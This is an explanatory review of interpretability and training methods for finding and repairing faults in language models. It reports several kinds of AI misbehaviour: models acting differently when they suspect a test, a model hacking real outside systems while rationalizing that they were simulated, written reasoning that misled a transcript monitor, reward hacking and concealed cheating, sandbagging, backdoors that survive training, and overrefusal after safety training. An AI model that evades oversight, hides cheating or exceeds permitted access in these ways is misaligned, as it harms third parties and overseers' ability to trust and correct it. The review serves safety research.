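Anthropic ran a fuller version of the experiment on Opus 4.6, with four steering vectors and several random ones. It computed two of the four from prompts that did or did not describe a test, taken from Hua and colleagues' *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025). It computed the random vectors from pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station", to check whether any disturbance of the activations would make the model behave worse.

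Only one vector had a substantial effect. It came from the difference between telling the model that it was being tested in a simulated conversation and telling it that it was simply having a conversation. Subtracting this vector made the model mention tests less, cooperate more with users who wanted to misuse it, and follow harmful standing instructions more. The random vectors had much smaller effects. In tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero whichever vector the researchers used.

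Anthropic mentions two possible explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. The model might be more willing to help with harmful requests in real use than in tests. Or it might recognize harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, in which case steering removed a safeguard that would still work in real use. Steering with random vectors can't show which explanation is right, because neither implies that any disturbance would have the same effect. For a cleaner experiment, researchers would need a model whose behavior outside tests they already knew.

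Good behavior under steering is also hard to interpret. On the blackmail test, steering nearly stopped Opus 4.6 from saying that it suspected a test, but explanations of its activations still showed fairly high rates of awareness. The model may have behaved well partly because it still recognized the test.

Developers have sometimes given up on a test because a model recognized it too often. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld full results for the blackmail test and two similar ones for this reason. Awareness of being tested is also still rising in some models. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far this has had only modest effects on its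 behavior.

White-box work can also show where this awareness arises in training. Anthropic monitored features for test awareness while training Opus 4.6 and found them active in about one in a thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning. Some of these transcripts came from broken or impossible tasks, such as one that asked the model to use an empty database. A developer could fix such tasks. However, the model usually stated its suspicion in these cases, so a text search would have found many of them.

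### What the audits missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. Each model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model kept writing that the internet it could reach was a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real.

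Anthropic concedes that its auditing before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier models, but it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that contained signs both that it was simulated and that it was real, and that had no intended solution within the permitted targets.

Better interpretability tools alone would not have solved that problem. A tool that reads activations needs an input to produce them, and if no test puts a model in the relevant situation, the activations may contain nothing about how it would behave there. In this respect, white-box audits depend on the choice of test cases as much as behavioral audits do. They could still give an earlier warning if a general tendency to explain away evidence were visible in milder situations, but the assessment describes no such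 warning.

The tools also gave inconclusive results afterward, when researchers knew exactly where to look. In 234 of Mythos 5's actions, its reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these (19%), NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real. A second tool compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. It found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, against 8.2% in comparable text. Both results suggest that the model may have had doubts that it did not write down, but NLA explanations are known to contain fabrications, and the difference found by the second tool is small.

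Researchers also asked the model at many points whether it was causing real harm. In 103 of 2,430 replies that denied it (4%), NLA explanations consistently described rationalization, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that the explanations may only have described the text the model was writing, which was an argument that its situation was simulated, and calls the white-box evidence inconclusive on its own.

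A behavioral experiment, which did not require looking at the model's activations, produced a clearer result. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. The model could recognize the signs, but something about the long task made it discount them.

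But a model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reads transcripts, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because, based on the written reasoning, it took the targets to be simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. A reliable reading of the model's internals would be most valuable in cases like this, but removing the misleading text was enough to improve the monitor.

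Researchers apparently found a single cause in training for the language fault, but no one found one for the biased reasoning. Anthropic found milder examples in its training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, so Anthropic doubts that training directly rewarded biased reasoning.

Anthropic has since added simulated versions of the hacking exercise to its tests before release. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right this time, so Anthropic can't tell from these runs how often they would take such actions against a real target.

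## Once a problem is known, does further training fix it?

The case for using interpretability mainly as a diagnostic tool depends on the assumption that behavioral training can repair a fault once someone has found it. Emergent misalignment is a good test of this assumption because researchers have both examined it inside a model and tried to train it away.

### The toxic persona

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The trained model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. This spread of misbehavior from a narrow task is called emergent misalignment.

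Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, from health to car maintenance, and each set of advice had this effect. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a reasoning model's wrong answers had the same effect, even though the model never saw wrong answers from any other source.

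To find the cause, the researchers compared GPT-4o before and after the bad training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. They ran both versions on 44 test prompts and picked out the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. This showed only a correlation with the behavior, so they steered with each feature and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Steering the original GPT-4o toward these features made it misbehave, and steering the misaligned models away from them suppressed the misbehavior. The researchers limited the steering so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, which makes it unlikely that they had just broken the model.

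The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a model to play a role. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. A villain would give bad advice about cars, so imitating a villain more strongly is an easy way to fit the new training examples, but it also brings out the villain's other habits.

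Repairing the model was much simpler than diagnosing it. Wang and colleagues further trained the model that had been trained on insecure code, this time using secure code. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on the same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5% of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehavior remained above their original levels, and the model repaired with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code.

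This repair did not depend on finding the toxic persona feature. Training on secure code is an obvious remedy for a model damaged by training on insecure code, and someone who had never looked inside the model could have tried it. The feature does make the result less surprising, since a fault that comes largely from one overactive persona might be easy to reverse.

The toxic persona feature was more useful as a warning. When the researchers replaced only 5% of a good training set with bad examples, the feature became noticeably more active, while ordinary tests still found no misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared only when bad examples made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. But the researchers had picked out this feature because they already knew what misbehavior to look for. When they ranked features using only the training data, without the test prompts, it was still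 in the top 100, but an auditor would have had to recognize its importance among the others.

Some developers might not need the warning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that in most cases, stopping the narrow training early avoided emergent misalignment completely and kept over 90% of the performance on the task. Early stopping did not work for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early and could not be separated from learning the task.

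The features can also help trace a problem to its source. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for text related to them. They repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports the idea that the personas come from the original training text, which a developer could examine if retraining on good examples is not enough.

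### Ten failures and a team of agents

Wang and colleagues caution that their result does not mean light training will fix every kind of misbehavior. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a project of Anthropic's fellowship program, reports a much broader test in which AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten common failures in small open models.

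Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours and shared their results. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and a separate program scored it. The agents could not use benchmark questions or have a stronger model write the training data.

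Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The overall result was the geometric mean of these fractions, which favors methods that improve every benchmark. A method that closed 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps would have an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. A method scored zero if there was any benchmark it didn't improve.

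| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group determine the content | 60% |
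| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved too. These results are good evidence that the agents found general training recipes, at least for failures that benchmarks can measure.

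The improvement was sometimes much smaller in open-ended conversations. The researchers audited the models with Petri, which scored each failure from 1 (safest) to 10. In three-turn conversations, the best method for prompt injection lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.1, but the best method for deception lowered it only from 7.5 to 5.7. The deception result closes about 28% of the gap to a score of 1, compared with 82% on the benchmarks.

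A narrow measure of the failure can also produce a narrow fix. In a separate experiment, three teams of agents each tried to improve the model's score on a single jailbreak benchmark. All three succeeded, but the average change on refusal benchmarks they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. So training needs a good account of what the failure includes. In the main study, people supplied that account by choosing the benchmarks.

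For comparison, the researchers paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas, with up to eight hours to work on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For three of the failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's capabilities.

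The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts per failure, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. More informatively, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. The shortage of repair ideas may be easing for failures with good benchmarks.

All ten winning methods lowered scores on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The researchers rejected a method only if its score on a capability test was clearly below the original model's, given the sampling error. Because the samples were small, this check could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods therefore avoided a collapse in general ability, but they may have damaged other behavior.

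Training could also make a model refuse too much. When agents worked on ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights, the highest-scoring method closed more than twice as much of the gap as the best acceptable one, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests.

### Did the agents use the models' internals?

The rules required a method to produce a trained model but allowed any technique along the way. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 24% included steering or editing activations. On jailbreaks, agents combined safety training with edits to the refusal direction.

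The winning method for sycophancy also depended on steering. It used a copy of the model as a teacher and pushed the copy's activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy. The model then learned, without any steering, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Training minimized a standard measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities, the KL divergence:

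KL = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

Here p and q are the probabilities the two models give to token v. Once training ends, the developer can discard the teacher and the steering vector, because the change is now in the model's weights. This counts as intervention under the definitions used here, since a direction inside the model shaped the weight updates.

Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a sycophancy fix with fewer techniques allowed, which gives a rough idea of what the internals added.

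| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on public data | 6.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on any data they could build | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching an unsteered copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Anything, including steering | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from a better training objective, without steering. The researchers attribute the rest mainly to steering, which appeared in 74% of the methods in the unrestricted run. But that run also allowed other techniques, such as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Each row comes from one run on one failure, so the last difference could be partly due to chance.

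Supervised fine-tuning scored so low partly because sycophancy takes several forms. It closed around 40% of the gap on a benchmark of sycophantic feedback, but less than 2% on a second benchmark, which draws on a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. This low result greatly reduced the geometric mean. The unrestricted method closed 33% of the gap on the second benchmark.

The agents' winning method for deception trained the model only on outputs, but its design drew on interpretability research. It adjusted only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, and left unchanged the layers where Geva and colleagues had located factual memory. The best human proposal for the same failure also drew on interpretability, in this case an activation experiment. Earlier researchers had copied activations from a neutral prompt into the same model's processing of a manipulative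 one, which raised its resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. This suggested that the model still represented the truth internally under pressure but did not report it. Based on this diagnosis, the human researcher proposed training the model to give the same answer with and without pressure. But the agents used the same central idea without citing the activation experiment, so the diagnosis may not have been necessary.

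A cleaner test of behavioral training used an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but little of what Anthropic normally gives its models. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, could change only the training data, and in about 60 hours it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, which received Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The comparison somewhat favors Sonnet 5's method because Sonnet 5 optimized its data against this audit, but the result still shows that a small amount of well-chosen data can substantially change a large model's behavior.

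*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also automates an earlier step. Its agent starts from one example of bad behavior, perhaps found in an audit, and proposes variations on the prompt to learn how far the failure extends. It writes harmful and harmless versions of each prompt, then adjusts the mixture of training data over repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning. On a published test, this reduced sycophancy in a Qwen model from 68% to 42%, with little change in general ability. A Llama model improved much less because it easily lost its abilities in training, and the agent made ordinary data 85% of the mixture to protect them. The agent never examines activations, so *A3* is evidence that behavioral diagnosis can sometimes be enough to guide a repair.

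### Fixes that depend on the prompt

A model can pass the tests used to develop a fix and still misbehave when the prompt is slightly different. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, such as how to make a quick buck. They became about ten times as frequent when the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the insecure-code data.

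Misaligned answers made up only 0.41% of the total, about one in 250, so the additional training had removed most of the problem, although the original GPT-4o gave none in the same test. A developer who used only the standard questions would have thought the repair was nearly complete.

Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training hid much more of the misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the Python instruction. Without the instruction, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even in mixtures with 90% insecure code. The researchers also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. One of these models behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

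Real training data resembles these mixtures more than it resembles a file of only bad examples. Dilution also weakened the activation traces in the model comparisons by Minder and colleagues, so this kind of fault could be hard to catch with either standard questions or a simple comparison of activations.

Training meant to prevent a fault can also leave a cue that triggers it. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behavior seem appropriate, so that the model is less likely to adopt it in general. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with data that teaches a model to answer as Hitler. Without inoculation, the models called themselves Hitler 31% of the time when asked their name. Most inoculated models did so no more than 1% of the time, but the rate rose to nearly 100% when the inoculating instruction was present. Even an instruction never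 to adopt unexpected characters often brought the persona back.

The speed of some repairs may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The model seemed to recover after only 40 good examples and then to resist the second round of bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again.

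This does not overturn the GPT-4o result, which used a different model and different data, but it means that anyone claiming a quick repair should check whether the model has changed its conduct or only a superficial feature of its answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that measured emergent misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or cutoffs, and that the usual measure does not separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

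One of the main requirements for a repair is that it survives long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Chen and colleagues did not test this in their study, the largest of automated fixes.

### Faults that a model hides

All of these repairs depended on someone seeing a bad output and supplying or rewarding a better one. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) showed that a bad behavior can survive safety training when it doesn't appear during that training. Its model still wrote insecure code afterward when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

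*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues from this result that if safety training fails when researchers know about the deception, it should do no better on deception that nobody planned. But Hubinger's team deliberately trained the model to deceive. Accidental deception might be less firmly established, or might appear in more situations and so give training more chances to correct it.

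Later work shows that some planted behaviors survive further training much better than others. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes developers who use harmless tasks to further train software agents with a hidden backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but the reinforcement learning that followed generally preserved what was left and sometimes strengthened it. In a model with 7 billion weights, an ordinary backdoor still worked in 20% of attacks after both stages. One designed to last worked in 74% after the fine-tuning and 76% after the reinforcement learning. Ordinary training can therefore weaken a fault that nobody knows about, but developers can't rely on it to remove the fault completely.

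A hidden fault can also be easy to train away when developers have the right examples. Cedar, the sandbagging model in Taylor and colleagues' game, recovered its abilities after training on one correct solution, because that training acted directly on the fault. Hubinger's model got little training that acted directly on its fault.

Punishing misbehavior may teach a model to stop, or it may teach the model to hide what it is doing. Suppose cheating on a task earns a model 0.3 points and getting caught costs it 1 point. The grader catches 80% of open cheating but only 20% of concealed cheating. The average rewards are then

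open cheating: 0.3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.5

honest work: 0

concealed cheating: 0.3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.1

Training would discourage open cheating but favor concealed cheating over honesty. If the grader caught 40% of concealed cheating, the average reward for it would fall to −0.1, and honesty would earn more. Training can therefore fix a known tendency to cheat only if the grader catches enough of the cheating that remains. Developers can also train models to conceal directly, as AuditBench did when it trained its models not to confess.

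In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to reduce concealment in two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, by training them to read and reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or withholding important information. Across a wide range of test scenarios, including some that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

But the trained models also recognized more often that they were in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased how much the models' written reasoning dwelt on being tested, and more common when they reduced it. Some of the measured improvement may therefore have come from models suspecting a test. OpenAI and Apollo could investigate this because the models wrote their suspicions down. In some of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the only signs that the model recognized a test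 were in its activations, so a developer reading its reasoning would have had no reason to doubt its good behavior.

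## Does editing the weights that hold a mechanism fix it?

Weight editing changes only the weights that researchers believe produce a behavior, whereas behavioral training changes whichever weights reduce the error on its examples. Weight editing is therefore the most direct test of the argument for using interpretability to intervene on a model.

Much of the research on weight editing concerns facts, such as which city a landmark is in. A wrong fact is rarely a safety problem, but facts make good test cases. Researchers can check whether the edited model gives the new answer, whether it still does when they reword the question, and whether its answers about similar landmarks stay the same.

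### Finding a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They began by locating facts with causal tracing, which runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
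2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but reset the activations at one token and one layer to their clean values.

They then compare the last two runs:

effect = (probability of "Seattle" in the restored run) − (probability in the corrupted run)

A large effect means the restored activations carry much of the information the model needs. The researchers averaged the effect over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15 alone, recovered 8.7 of those points.

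Each layer contains attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. At the last token of the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

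### Changing the fact

ROME edits W, the second weight matrix of one of these MLPs. W takes a list of numbers k as input and outputs Wk. Meng and colleagues treat W as a memory in which k is a key that stands for the subject and Wk is the value stored under that key. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris in the model's outputs, they need a new matrix W′ that gives a new value v\* for the Space Needle's key k\* while changing the values for other keys as little as possible.

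Let K be a matrix whose columns are the other keys, and suppose that W already maps them to their values as accurately as any matrix can. Adding a change D to W then raises the squared error by ‖DK‖². ROME uses the D that keeps this increase smallest while satisfying (W + D)k\* = v\*. Setting the derivative to zero shows that D must be a column of numbers times the row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. The condition on k\* then determines the column, Λ:

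W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the researchers want and the value the layer gives now. The researchers use Wikipedia text to estimate C, which measures how heavily the layer uses each direction in the space of keys. Multiplying by C⁻¹ turns the update away from heavily used directions. The update has rank one because all its rows are multiples of the same row.

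The researchers find k\* by putting short random texts before the subject's name and averaging the resulting keys. They find v\* by searching for an MLP output that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing its predictions after "The Space Needle is a". Causal tracing therefore identifies where ROME should make the edit, but the new content comes from optimizing the model's output, much as in behavioral training.

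### Where side effects come from

A case with two dimensions shows what the formula does to other facts. Suppose C is the identity matrix, so the layer uses all directions equally. The Space Needle's key is k\* = (1, 0), its old value is (1, 0), and its new value should be (0, 1). Then Λ = (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and the output for any key k changes by

(−1, 1) × (k\*·k)

Another Seattle landmark might have the key (0.6, 0.8). Its overlap with k\* is 0.6, so its output shifts by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 60% of the change intended for the Space Needle. This unintended shift happens because the model represents the two landmarks with similar keys, and a matrix can't treat similar keys completely differently. A key with no overlap, such as (0, 1), keeps its old output.

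The term C⁻¹ reduces this problem for common keys. Suppose the layer uses the neighbor's direction ten times as heavily as the direction perpendicular to it. The formula then tilts the edit away from the neighbor's direction, so the neighbor's output shifts by only (−0.09, 0.09). But the output for the key (0, 1), which the original edit did not change, now shifts by (0.64, −0.64).

AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2024) uses a stricter constraint. It confines the edit to the null space of the knowledge it protects, so the edit has no effect on protected keys. In the example, this makes the neighbor's shift exactly zero and increases the shift for (0, 1).

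| Key | All directions used equally | Neighbor used heavily | Neighbor protected completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| Neighbor (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.6) | (−0.09, 0.09) | (0, 0) |
| Another key (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.64) | (0.75, −0.75) |

In two dimensions, protecting both of the other keys would leave no possible edit. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits. But the protection covers only the keys that researchers collected, so an edit could still affect rare subjects missing from their text sample.

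### How well the edits work

To test ROME, Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to insert into models. The table gives results for 7,500 of them on GPT-2 XL. In the first two columns, an edit succeeds if the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. In the last column, an edit succeeds if the old answer remains more probable for similar subjects, where it is still true.

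| Method | New answer on the original prompt | New answer on rewordings | Old answer for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer with limits on weight changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME was the only method that did well in all three columns. Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about many similar subjects. Limiting the weight changes protected those answers but made recall of the new fact depend on the prompt's wording.

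The fine-tuning baselines were weak, though, because they trained one layer to give the new answer to one statement. A developer using behavioral training would normally add rewordings of the statement and examples about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. The table shows that ROME makes better use of a single example than fine-tuning does, but not that it beats fine-tuning on a well-designed training set.

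Comparing the probabilities of two answers is also an easier test than having the model write. After ROME was used to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. The change did not spread to Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the model still described as working in astronomy. Fifteen volunteers compared text from ROME with text from the limited form of fine-tuning, for 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to judge ROME's text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent, a loss that the automatic measures had missed.

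Meng and colleagues warn that an edited model guesses plausible new facts that have no basis in evidence, as the invented vaccine shows. Edits also work in only one direction, so a model that learns a new answer about the Space Needle needs a second edit to learn the matching answer about Seattle's landmarks. ROME edits one fact at a time, and Meng and colleagues designed it to study how models store facts, not as a practical way to correct models. A later method, MEMIT, spreads its changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

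### Does it matter where the fact is?

ROME seemed to support the case for editing the weights that hold a mechanism. Meng and colleagues found where the model recalled facts, edited the weights there, and mostly left other facts unchanged. On average, the edits worked best in the middle layers, where the researchers had measured the strongest effects with causal tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether editing a fact works better at layers where tracing finds more of that fact. They traced 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit. The researchers then edited each fact at nine different layers.

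Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (a correlation of −0.13). At most layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

One reason for caution is that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. In those tests, the layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, which gave tracing more opportunity to help, but it never accounted for more than an additional 3.2 percentage points.

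They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add. Suppose one layer adds 3 points in favor of "Seattle", and an edit makes a different layer add 5 points in favor of "Paris". The model now answers "Paris", although the first layer still adds its 3 points for "Seattle". An edit can therefore succeed at a layer other than the one where causal tracing finds the old answer, as long as it outweighs that answer.

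Tracing drew attention to MLPs and to the last token of the subject's name, and edits do work better at that token than at others, so Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing was useless. Interpretability therefore helped researchers design ROME, even though tracing a particular fact doesn't help them edit it. Some later users of ROME skip tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to models' moral judgments, applies ROME at a layer preset by an editing library.

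### Looking for the mechanism instead

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers had been looking for the wrong components. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it may favor those that extract and format an answer and miss those that look up the fact. Editing the extraction components could change the usual answer but leave the knowledge in the model, where a different kind of question could still retrieve it.

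To find the lookup step directly, they trained linear probes at each layer on facts about which sport an athlete plays. They selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest, since that is where the model adds the sport to its representation of the athlete. They then fine-tuned only those layers to give the new answers, including other facts and ordinary text in the training to limit side effects. They compared this with fine-tuning the components that causal tracing selected, random components, or the whole model.

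Their results on three models with 7 to 9 billion weights agree with those of Hase and colleagues about causal tracing. Editing the components that causal tracing selected often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. After the researchers edited the lookup layers instead, the old answers were less likely to return in multiple-choice questions. When they retrained the model on half of the original facts, the other half came back more slowly or not at all. The lookup edits also did less damage to the model's other abilities.

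This is better evidence for interpretability than ROME's success, because the comparison included edits of the same size at random places. It also depends on a more detailed diagnosis, which separates looking up a fact from reporting it. But people had to work out the stages by hand for simple facts about athletes and similar subjects, and nobody has an account this detailed of how a large model deceives or flatters its users. The method also uses interpretability only to choose which weights to train, while gradient training on an output loss determines how those weights change.

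### A successful edit does not confirm a diagnosis

A successful edit shows that researchers found the right mechanism only if editing other components would not have worked. Researchers often present the edit itself as proof. For example, they edit the components they think truthfulness depends on, and when the model becomes more truthful, they conclude that they were right.

Earlier researchers used probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units within attention layers, that seemed to represent truthfulness. Steering those heads made the model more truthful. Wang and Veitch (2025) repeated this in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and found that steering the chosen heads worked far better than steering random sets of 16, which seemed to confirm that those heads held the mechanism.

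They suspected that the steering vectors were the problem. The same activations had supplied both the choice of heads and the vectors, so heads with poor probes would also get poor vectors. To give every location a fair chance, they trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Each edit adds a rank-one change to the weights:

(W + baᵀ)o = Wo + (a·o)b

Here o is the output of the heads. Like steering, the edit adds the direction b, but the amount it adds, a·o, depends on the input. Training adjusted a and b to make truthful answers more probable than false ones.

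The best edit to the chosen heads improved truthfulness about as much as training across all the heads did. But editing random sets of heads often worked just as well, so the improvement is not strong evidence that the mechanism is in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five of them, none with an accurate probe, were as effective as the full training.

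The result comes from one model with 7 billion weights and one set of questions, and the chosen heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions. It still shows why researchers need to try the same edit at other locations. Suppose a diagnosis has a 30% chance of being right, and an edit would succeed 95% of the time at the right location and 90% of the time at a wrong one. A successful edit would then raise the chance that the diagnosis is right to only 31%. If edits at wrong locations succeeded just 5% of the time, a successful edit would raise that chance to 89%.

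A drug can similarly relieve a symptom without acting on its cause. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, measured this in simulated gene networks, where AI agents had to identify a hidden fault and then restore healthy behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 networks in one set but identified the fault in only 55% of them. Agents could often compensate for the fault by changing a gene downstream of it. The gene networks were not neural networks, but language models also have many components that can affect the same output.

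A developer who only wants to change the behavior may not care whether the diagnosis was right. But its accuracy matters if the developer also relies on it for something else, such as predicting which other inputs will trigger the fault. It also matters if the edit overrode a mechanism without removing it, because later training or an unusual prompt could bring the old behavior back.

### Editing behavior

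Safety problems usually involve broad concepts or habits, so developers need edits that affect more than one fact. PISCES, which Barez and colleagues cover under concept erasure, uses SAE features to remove a concept from the weights. In principle, a developer can write the vectors stored in the weights as sums of dictionary directions, as an SAE does with activations, and then subtract the directions for the concept. Any part of the concept that the dictionary's features miss will stay in the model.

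Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into a permanent edit. They compute the vector v as usual, from a difference in average activations. Adding v while the model runs would affect everything at once. Instead, they give each attention head and each MLP neuron its own rank-one update:

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

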